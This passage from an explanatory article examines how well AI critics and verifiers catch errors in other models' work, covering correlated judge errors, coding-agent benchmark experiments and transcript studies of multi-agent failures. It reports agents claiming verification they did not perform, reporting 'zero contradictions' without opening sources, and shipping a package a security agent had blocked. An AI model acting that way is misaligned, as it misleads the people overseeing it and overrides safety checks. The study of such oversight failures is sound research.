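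(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches a / s, or 0.72 / 0.78 in the example. That ratio is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the producer's own accuracy from the precision to get the "verifier gain", which is 12.3 percentage points here. Across 144 producer-verifier pairs, this measure predicted the actual improvement better as more attempts were allowed, up to ten.

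The first row of the table shows that rejecting work can reduce the number of right answers when there is no second attempt. The system delivers 72 right answers, while the producer alone would have delivered 80. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent. When the agent had one attempt per software bug, a verifier that blocked doubtful fixes lowered the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

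Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no amount of computing raises the ceiling. If a stronger model is right 95% of the time on its first attempt, the example producer can't match it by retrying, because only 92.3% of its accepted answers are right.

The assumption that attempts are alike is also too generous. Easy questions tend to pass early, so the questions that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones, on which an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on short programming tasks:

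- 58% of the tasks are easy, and the model gets them right on 87% of attempts.
- 42% are hard, and it gets them right on 13% of attempts.
- The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

With these values, about 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. In the researchers' experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free.

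### Adding a second critic

Suppose the system adds a second critic with the same error rates as the first, and the two make mistakes independently. If either critic can reject an answer, it passes only when both accept it, which happens for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong answers and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of right ones.

| Rule | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Flags that are justified | Errors among answers passed |
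|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 70% | 10% | 64% | 7.7% |
| Either of two can reject | 91% | 19% | 54% | 2.7% |
| Both must object | 49% | 1% | 92% | 11.4% |

Letting either critic reject an answer suits work where missed errors do more harm than false alarms, and requiring both to object suits work where the reverse is true. The first rule becomes impractical as more critics are added. With five independent critics, any of which can reject, the system catches 99.8% of errors but also flags 41% of correct answers. Rules that require unanimous approval have also failed in practice.

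All these figures depend on independence. Let r be the correlation between the two critics' mistakes, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the critics always err together. The chance that both miss an error is then

0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7

and a similar formula applies to false alarms. If either critic can reject, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
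|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 12% |
| 1 | 70% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second critic raises the share of errors caught by 13 percentage points instead of 21. At 0.8, it adds only 4 points but still requires a full extra review.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The correlation between two models' errors is often around 0.4 and sometimes much higher. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models that were current in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of mostly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. It was only slightly higher for models from the same company than for models from different companies (0.53 against 0.46 on the easy mix, and 0.40 against 0.38 on the harder set). Using a critic from another company therefore reduces the correlation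 only slightly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

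k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost exactly the same as its best single member (71.8%).

Average correlations between pairs of models can also hide mistakes that every model makes. Chen gave 67 models a set of competition maths problems, and all 67 got the same 5.2% wrong, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is imprecise because it comes from just 17 problems, but it suggests that some errors would remain however many critics were added.

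Most of these studies measure models answering questions, not reviewing someone else's answers. Iyengar's data come closer to a review loop. Eight models judged solutions to maths problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, and a third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of them. A single judge accepted 51% of wrong solutions on average, while a majority of nine judgements did slightly worse, accepting 53%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, majority voting accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and final accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points. A developer can't tell which case applies without testing the critics on answers known to be right or wrong.

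Correlated errors between producer and critic lower the 70% catch rate itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. A critic that shares the producer's wrong answer will approve it. As a result, models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when different companies had built the models.

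Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a way to separate shared mistakes from ordinary accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore measure similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

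where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. All nine judges in their experiment gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was the more accurate of the two (51% against 41%).

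Lu and colleagues found the same bias in verifiers, which accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the producer's. Verification helped most when the producer and verifier came from different model families, and least when a model checked itself.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The main argument for using critics is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this "verification asymmetry". For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, but filling it in may take an hour. If the argument holds, a model can catch errors in work it could not have done itself, and when two models both fail to solve a problem, one of them may still spot a bad solution.

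*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports this by proving that a model trained to score answers can learn to score right answers above wrong ones while its own chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. One of the paper's test problems is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route can be very hard to find but is easy to check.

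Across 37 models and nine sets of questions, Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most on maths and logic puzzles. They helped less on factual questions, where a model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it.

Checking works best on formal proofs. A proof checker is a program that tests every step against fixed rules, and Stroebl and colleagues treat it as a verifier that never accepts a wrong proof. With such a verifier, the 7.7% ceiling disappears. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), retrying against a perfect verifier always ends without error, after an average of 1 / (1 − ε) attempts, where ε is the producer's error rate. The example producer would need 1.25 attempts on average.

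A proof checker confirms only the statement it receives. If a model mistranslated the original question into formal language, a valid proof may answer the wrong question. Translating twice and comparing the results can catch such errors, but not when both translations are wrong in the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming tasks into formal specifications. On one benchmark, 25% of pairs of wrong specifications had the same meaning when both were in the same formal language, compared with 22% when they were in different ones.

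Proofs in ordinary English offer less certainty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method in which one model tries to break the economic theorems that another proposes. The paper notes that failing to break a claim does not prove it correct, and that a false step both models accept would go undetected.

A program with tests falls between these cases, since tests miss whatever their author did not foresee. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

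Tests can also reject good work. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared model-written checking programs with direct judgements by a language model on tasks that agents carry out on websites. The programs accepted a smaller share of failed outcomes than the language model did (3.5% versus 31.7%), but also a smaller share of successful ones (77.8% versus 98.6%).

An open-ended report is the hardest case. *Specifications* (2024) argues that verification may fail when the definition of a correct solution is ambiguous, and nobody has written down exactly what makes a good report on heat pumps. Parts of the report are still easy to check. To test the −20 °C claim, a critic only has to read the cited page, which takes much less work than researching the claim from scratch. Deciding whether the report left out a better type of heat pump is harder, because the critic would have to redo much of the research.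 Whether the report gives too much weight to cost over noise depends partly on what the council wants. A single catch rate such as 70% therefore describes a report critic poorly, since the critic may catch nearly every bad citation and almost no omissions.

### What a disagreement tells the user

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a user should put on a critic's objection. It is easiest to apply with odds:

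odds of error after an objection = odds before × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

The example producer gets 20 answers wrong for every 80 right, so the odds of error start at 1 to 4. The critic flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so an objection multiplies the odds by seven, to 7 to 4. That is a 64% chance of error, which matches the share of flags that are justified. For the producer that is right 95% of the time, an objection raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 7 to 19, or a 27% chance of error. An objection to this producer's answer is a good reason to check it, but the answer is still probably right.

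A pass from the critic is also evidence that an answer is right, because the critic passes 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. A pass therefore divides the odds of error by three. For a producer that is right 80% of the time, the odds of error fall from 1:4 to 1:12, which again gives an error rate of 7.7%.

If two independent critics both object, the odds that the answer is wrong rise by a factor of 49, and the chance of error is 92%. If the critics' mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, the factor is only about 12.5 and the chance of error is 76%. A user who treats two such correlated objections as independent will be overconfident that the answer is wrong.

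Suppose instead that a critic objects to 40% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. The factor is 40 / 40 = 1, so an objection from this critic should not change the user's mind, however well it is written. Agreement can be just as uninformative, as it was in the experiment on used-car prices. How often a critic objects overall therefore doesn't show whether it is a good critic, because only the difference between the two rates matters.

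A checker can be informative when it objects but uninformative when it approves. In the *AgentProofBench* results, a rejection by the checking programs multiplies the odds of failure by about 4, while a rejection by the language model multiplies them by nearly 50. Approval by the programs divides the odds of failure by about 22, while approval by the language model divides them by only 3. The factor of 50 is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 72 checks. Still, a user of both checkers should give more weight to the language model's objections and the programs' approvals.

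A notice such as "a second AI disagrees" does not include the rates needed for these calculations. The rates also vary between questions, and Iyengar found that judges' accuracy on GPQA changed with question difficulty. A written critique lets the user check the specific objection instead of relying on averages.

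## Benchmark experiments on adding a critic

In early experiments, asking a language model to correct itself often made its answers worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review their own reasoning without outside feedback, and accuracy fell. Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that a survey of this research by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) attributed the failures to models' difficulty in finding errors rather than fixing them. The survey also recommended comparing any correction method with a baseline that uses a similar amount of computation.

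Since then, developers have given models more outside feedback. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, so it doesn't have to find the mistake by rereading its code. Newer models also check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Qwen3 models used them in 96% of solutions and DeepSeek's reasoning models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. An extra self-check added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, perhaps because they had already checked their work.

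### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent's work

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, chosen to include easy, medium and hard ones. Each model attempted each task three times. Without an added check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

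The table gives the range of average gains, in percentage points, for each group of designs. Costs are multiples of what the agent spends with no added check.

| Type of check | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
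| Self-check at the end | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 when the system rejects the work |
| Separate critic at the end | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less to run than six of the seven models it reviewed. It listed the task's requirements, ran the agent's work to test each one, and sent the agent any that the work did not meet. The agent then revised its work, and the system accepted the new version without another review.

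In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. It tested its pattern and declared the task finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern and passed the final test, whereas the same model failed in a run without a critic. In another run, the critic correctly found that cancelled jobs were not finishing their clean-up, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could fix the problem.

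Some of the self-check designs told the agent that an automated check had found its work incomplete, although no check had taken place. The most successful version sent this message when the agent tried to finish, or after 80% of its time had passed. It raised accuracy by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, this uninformative objection helped almost as much as the best critic. The critic's findings seem to have mattered more on Terminal-Bench, where the best critic raised accuracy by 9.5 points. Designs that always rejected the work cost about 50% more than no check, while the critics added at most 4%.

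### Gains and losses by model

These averages combine very different results across models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max gained up to 19.0 points from a critic, while Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 1.2 points with the same design. On SWE-bench, Kimi gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each lost 3.4 points with one of the four designs. Across both benchmarks, adding a critic lowered accuracy in 5 of 56 combinations of model and design, while self-checks at the end lowered it in 27 of 112.

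Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, because one extra success among about 90 attempts changes a model's score by about a point. The SWE-bench average depends heavily on Kimi. Without Kimi, the best critic's gain falls from 6.6 points to 4.8, while the best self-check's rises from 6.2 to 6.7. The evidence that a critic beats a self-check is therefore much stronger on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench.

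Zhang and colleagues also created VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as building a playable game or an interactive chart. Raters compared work made with and without each check, without knowing which was which. A check's score is the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost. The four critic designs averaged between +13.2 and +23.8 points, but one model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for much of this, with scores between +71.1 and +92.0. Without it, the averages range from about +4 to +13.

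### More context, more rounds and more critics

Two of the coding critics saw only the task and the agent's file changes, while the other two also saw the full record of the agent's work. Within each pair, one critic worked mainly from the task, and the other also tried to disprove the agent's claims. On VisualBench, the researchers instead varied whether the critic had to look at the finished product.

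| What the critic saw | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | VisualBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | +5.9 and +6.9 | +5.1 and +6.6 | +21.2 and +23.8 |
| Full record | +8.4 and +9.5 | +3.9 and +6.1 | +13.2 and +21.6 |

Giving the critic the full record raised the critic's own cost by 29–43% on the coding benchmarks and did not consistently help, so Zhang and colleagues recommend showing it only the task and the changes by default.

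On Terminal-Bench, they also tried up to four rounds of review and up to four critics. When several critics reviewed the same version, the agent received all their objections together and revised once.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
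| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics did nearly as well as four rounds and cost 19% less, mostly because the agent restarted its work less often. All four critics were copies of the same model, so their shared mistakes limited what the extra copies could add. Extra rounds did not help every model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

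*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found no benefit from a second round when Claude looked for planted errors in programs and documents. False alarms rose by 62%, and Claude did not find a larger share of the errors. Zhang and colleagues may have had a different result because their critics could run each revised program, which gave them new evidence every round.

### Fresh context, a different model or more computing

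A critic may help because it starts in a fresh context, because it is a different model, or because it adds computation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding critics changed all three at once.

| Condition | Fresh context | Different model | Extra computing | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check at the end | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate critic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same model as critic, in a new session | Yes | No | Yes | No |
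| More attempts for the same money | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The experiment shows that extra computing alone is unlikely to explain the Terminal-Bench result. Rejecting the agent's work and making it check itself used more computing than any of the critics, but even the best version of this gained only about as much as the weakest critic. However, the critics' instructions were different from those for the self-checks and much more detailed. A developer can conclude that this combination of critic, instructions and fresh context worked, but not which part was responsible.

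The critic was a Qwen model, so if critics helped mainly by coming from a different model family than the producer, the two Qwen producers should have gained the least. They gained the most on Terminal-Bench, averaging 14.9 and 10.4 points across the four critic designs, but averaged only 1.2 and 4.0 points on SWE-bench. These results don't clearly show that a critic from another family is better, though two models are too few to settle the question.

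Song tried to separate the effect of a fresh context from that of a different model. The test reused the errors that *Cross-Context Review* had planted in work written by Claude. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude did in a fresh session, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Claude.

The models found partly different errors. Together, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also has no raw output for the Claude reviews, so their results are hard to check. The study did not measure whether the errors were repaired.

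### Spending the money on more attempts

Some experiments do not separate the benefit of a critique from the benefit of a second try. *Critic-Guided Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reasoning for Reliable Mathematical Problem Solving* (Sharif and Rehman, 2026) reports that a critic raised a small model's accuracy on school maths problems by up to 13%. However, the paper counts a problem as solved if either of two rounds produced an acceptable solution. Under that rule, a model that is right 75% of the time would score almost 94% with two independent attempts and no critique.

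Zhang and colleagues did not compare their critic with extra attempts at the same cost, but a rough calculation is possible. On Terminal-Bench, the critics added at most 25% to the cost, enough to pay for a second attempt at one task in four. Suppose that second attempts are independent and that a perfect selector keeps the better one. With a baseline of 55.1%, the gain would be

0.25 × 0.449 × 0.551 = 0.062

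or 6.2 percentage points. The best critic gained 9.5. On SWE-bench, the extra 4% would buy less than one point, compared with at least 3.9 from the critics.

This suggests that a cheap critic was better value than repeating randomly chosen tasks. A system with a perfect verifier could do better by repeating only the failed tasks, gaining about 14 points on Terminal-Bench for the same money.

More attempts can be a better use of money when tests can pick out a correct answer. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared independent attempts with agent-based reasoning on 216 competitive programming problems. The independent attempts were more accurate both for the same cost and for the same number of model calls. However, the experiment tested agents in general rather than critics, and competitive programming problems are unusually self-contained.

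Extra attempts can make an agent perform worse if it has no good way to choose among them. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several actions at each step and takes the most popular one. On one set of web tasks, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with 20. A likely reason is that proposals with the same meaning but different wording split the vote.

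A trained critic can make the choice instead. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), the best critic chose a successful attempt from sets of eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A version trained differently did worse than chance, at 45.6%. When the best critic stopped the system as soon as an attempt looked good enough, the system needed an average of only 1.35 attempts and still did much better than random selection.

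Agents can also share what they learn before a verifier chooses between their results. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that, for the same number of agents, several small teams did better than either separate agents or one big team, and that their advantage over separate agents grew with the number of agents. But the paper notes that choosing the best team would be another problem without a verifier.

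### Choosing an attempt by score

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, describe a way to choose between complete attempts using scores rather than written critiques. An ordinary AI judge gives each attempt a single number, so two attempts often tie. Their verifier uses the probability that the model assigns to every possible number:

score = sum of (probability of each number × its value)

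Suppose a model gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 4. An ordinary judge would score both attempts 5, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9. The verifier uses a 20-point scale and repeats each comparison eight times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its record is free of signs of failure.

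To find the best attempt, the system arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any bias the model has toward one position. The system then compares the leading attempts with all the others and picks the one with the best average result.

The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among five attempts by the much stronger GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. The success rate rose from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%, or about three more tasks out of 89. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

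On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among three attempts, each from a different model. Its choices solved 78.2% of the tasks, only 1.4 points more than the best of the three models solved alone (76.8%). The three models averaged 76.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

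Kwok and colleagues also compared these results with public leaderboards, but the other entries there use different models and surrounding software, so the comparison with a single attempt from the same set is more informative. They did not test whether a critic and a revision would have gained more for the same money.

Two tests compared the new scoring method with an ordinary judge more directly. On 500 pairs of robot videos, the same model picked the video showing more progress 87.4% of the time with the new method and 70.8% with ordinary scores. In 100 repeated comparisons of two attempts to speed up a database query, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. The new method preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The new method is better for a system that has to choose one attempt, but a tie may be more useful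 to a user who wants to know whether the verifier is sure.

### Central checking and the spread of errors

When several agents divide a task, one agent's mistake can end up in the final answer unless another agent notices it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving them all similar computing budgets. In the independent teams, the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, while in the centralised teams an orchestrator assigned the work, cross-checked the results and combined them.

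| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent team | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents debating each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Team with an orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator plus debate | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The error amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text of the agents' runs. The figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself did not predict how well a team performed.

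The orchestrator seems to have undone much of the damage caused by splitting up the work, but teams with an orchestrator were no better on average than a single agent. The orchestrator planned and combined the work as well as checking it, so the experiment cannot show how much of its apparent benefit came from checking.

The averages also combine opposite effects on different tasks. Teams with an orchestrator solved 63.1% of the financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game *Minecraft*, they solved 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. In the financial tasks, agents could research different parts of a company separately, but each step in *Minecraft* depended on the one before. On Terminal-Bench, teams with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent (27.8% versus 34.4%), although this comparison used only 20 tasks per model.

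Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks. But Zhang and colleagues' critics improved results on SWE-bench, where the baseline was already 70.9%. One explanation is that their producer kept the whole task in one context and dealt with the critic only at the end. A developer can therefore add a reviewer without the drawbacks of dividing the work.

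### Work without an answer key

Most of these experiments use a test or an answer key to judge the work, which makes some false alarms look harmless. If a critic's false alarm leads to a needless change in a program that still passes its tests, the score stays the same. In the councillor's report, a false alarm could lead the producer to delete a correct fact about heat pumps, and no test would catch the deletion.

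Scoring reviewers against an answer key can also penalise good ones. Song counted a finding as correct only if it matched a planted error, so a reviewer would have received a lower score for finding a real mistake that Song had not planted.

In a coding task, the critic can often prove its objection, as it did by finding a log line that the search pattern missed. But it cannot run a test to show that the heat-pump report pays too little attention to noise. The producer might respond to that objection by adding a paragraph that makes the report longer without helping the councillor decide.

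VisualBench is closer to open-ended work because people judged the results. But its tasks listed specific requirements, such as at least four levels in a brick-breaking game, and the raters followed a checklist. The raters also chose between two versions, so the one they preferred could still have been poor. Benchmarks of research reports, such as the one Microsoft used for its review feature, are closer to the councillor's case, but they score the report rather than the decision it leads to.

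## How reviews fail: evidence from transcripts and error analyses

Benchmark scores measure how much a critic helps on average. To find out why a particular review let an error through, researchers read transcripts, which record what each agent wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. They look for the point where the error entered, anything later that contradicted it, and what the agents did next.

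If the councillor's report still contained the −20 °C claim, the transcript would show why. The critic might never have opened the cited page, it might have opened the page and approved the claim anyway, or the producer might have ignored its objection. Each fault needs a different fix, but the councillor would see the same report in every case.

### The MAST labels

Many of these analyses use labels from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Three annotators independently labelled the same 15 transcripts and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The researchers then used a language model to label many more. *MASIF* (2026) puts the total at 1,642 transcripts from seven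 multi-agent frameworks.

The verification group has three labels. "Premature termination" means the agents stopped too early. "No or incomplete verification" means no agent checked the result properly, and "incorrect verification" means an agent checked the result but reached the wrong verdict.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs and assign these labels. Claude labeled 44 runs as having missing or incomplete verification and 44 as having incorrect verification, and some runs received both labels. Almost all the runs came from two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. The researchers did not compare Claude's labels with human ones, but they did compare where Claude and human annotators located the mistake in 88 runs. The two locations were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs.

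A failure label describes a symptom, which can have different causes. In the 44 runs labeled as incorrect verification, the original fault was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. A verifier could have caught an invented fact by asking for its source. But after a garbled handoff, it might approve a sound solution to the wrong task, however carefully it checked that solution.

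Newer models still make verification errors. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 transcripts of agents diagnosing computer outages. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across three models, and for Gemini-3-Flash it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. The agents often declared success without checks such as confirming that an alert had cleared. These agents were judging their own work, so the result is weak evidence about separate critics. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that consult stronger models, found that incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input were the main errors in failed runs.

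### What failed runs cannot show

Reading only failed runs makes ordinary errors look more dangerous than they are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which agents read each other's answers and then answered again. It analysed 3,211 failed debates and, for comparison, 500 successful ones, 91.2% of which contained at least one error.

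| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in failed and successful debates, so it does not explain why some failed. Agreeing too early was more common in failed debates, but how often debates with early agreement fail depends on how often the system fails overall. If the rates in the table held, 78% of debates with early agreement would fail in a system that fails half the time, compared with 16% in a system that fails 5% of the time.

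The way researchers choose which error to record can also hide successful repairs. Wang and colleagues found that the agents did not fully remove the error in any of the 95 runs. But for each run, Claude recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any error the agents had fixed. In 11 runs, Claude placed the original error later than the human annotators had, usually because the agents had already repaired the mistake the annotators chose.

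### Evidence that nobody uses

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the transcript contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

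An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but this often changed little. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator can detect that its agents are stuck in a loop. It then chose a different next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private files. The researchers found no case of an agent fetching a document again or repeating a query to check another agent's factual claim. One agent accepted website text quoted by another and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

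In one software release, a security agent correctly marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway because the message could not stop the release. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe which failures occur rather than how often, and most of their agents were not assigned to review others. The critics that improved coding results in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were explicitly told to test each requirement, so the lack of checking here may reflect the agents' instructions rather than their abilities.

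### A committee that could not approve

A review step can also fail because of how the software handles a technical error. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem. In the problem, two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the goal is to find the largest share of bits that can be erased with the message still getting through. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3.

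A prover agent wrote the proofs, and a coordinator passed on any attempt that claimed to be complete. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed it, and all three had to approve. In three runs costing $5,694, twelve attempts reached this stage, and the committee rejected all of them. In ten of the twelve cases, the following happened:

1. The Claude verifier returned no review that the program could read, or its connection failed.
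2. The program recorded "not approved", exactly as it would for a faulty proof. This default prevents a technical error from letting an unchecked proof through.
3. Because approval had to be unanimous, this one entry rejected the attempt regardless of the other two reviews.
4. The run continued normally, and nothing told the operator that a review was missing.

Each rule is cautious on its own, but together they made approval impossible in those ten cases. The fault changed no outcomes, because GPT returned a real review of all twelve attempts and approved none. But in those cases the system would have rejected even a correct proof, and the rejection would have looked ordinary to the operator.

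Wang and colleagues found a technical error with the opposite effect. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then issued a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures.

In the proof system, Gemini also approved proofs too readily. It approved three attempts that GPT rejected, praising the work in terms such as "mathematically rigorous". With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert checked these three proofs, so GPT may have been wrong to reject them. Gemini had also written ten of the twelve attempts, so it may have been lenient toward its own work. Xu and colleagues credit the use of different models with stopping the three proofs, but they did not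 test whether a second review by Gemini would also have stopped them.

### Critiques stored as facts

The proof system kept a library of lemmas, small results that later attempts could reuse. An extractor agent collected them from the proofs and the reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs.

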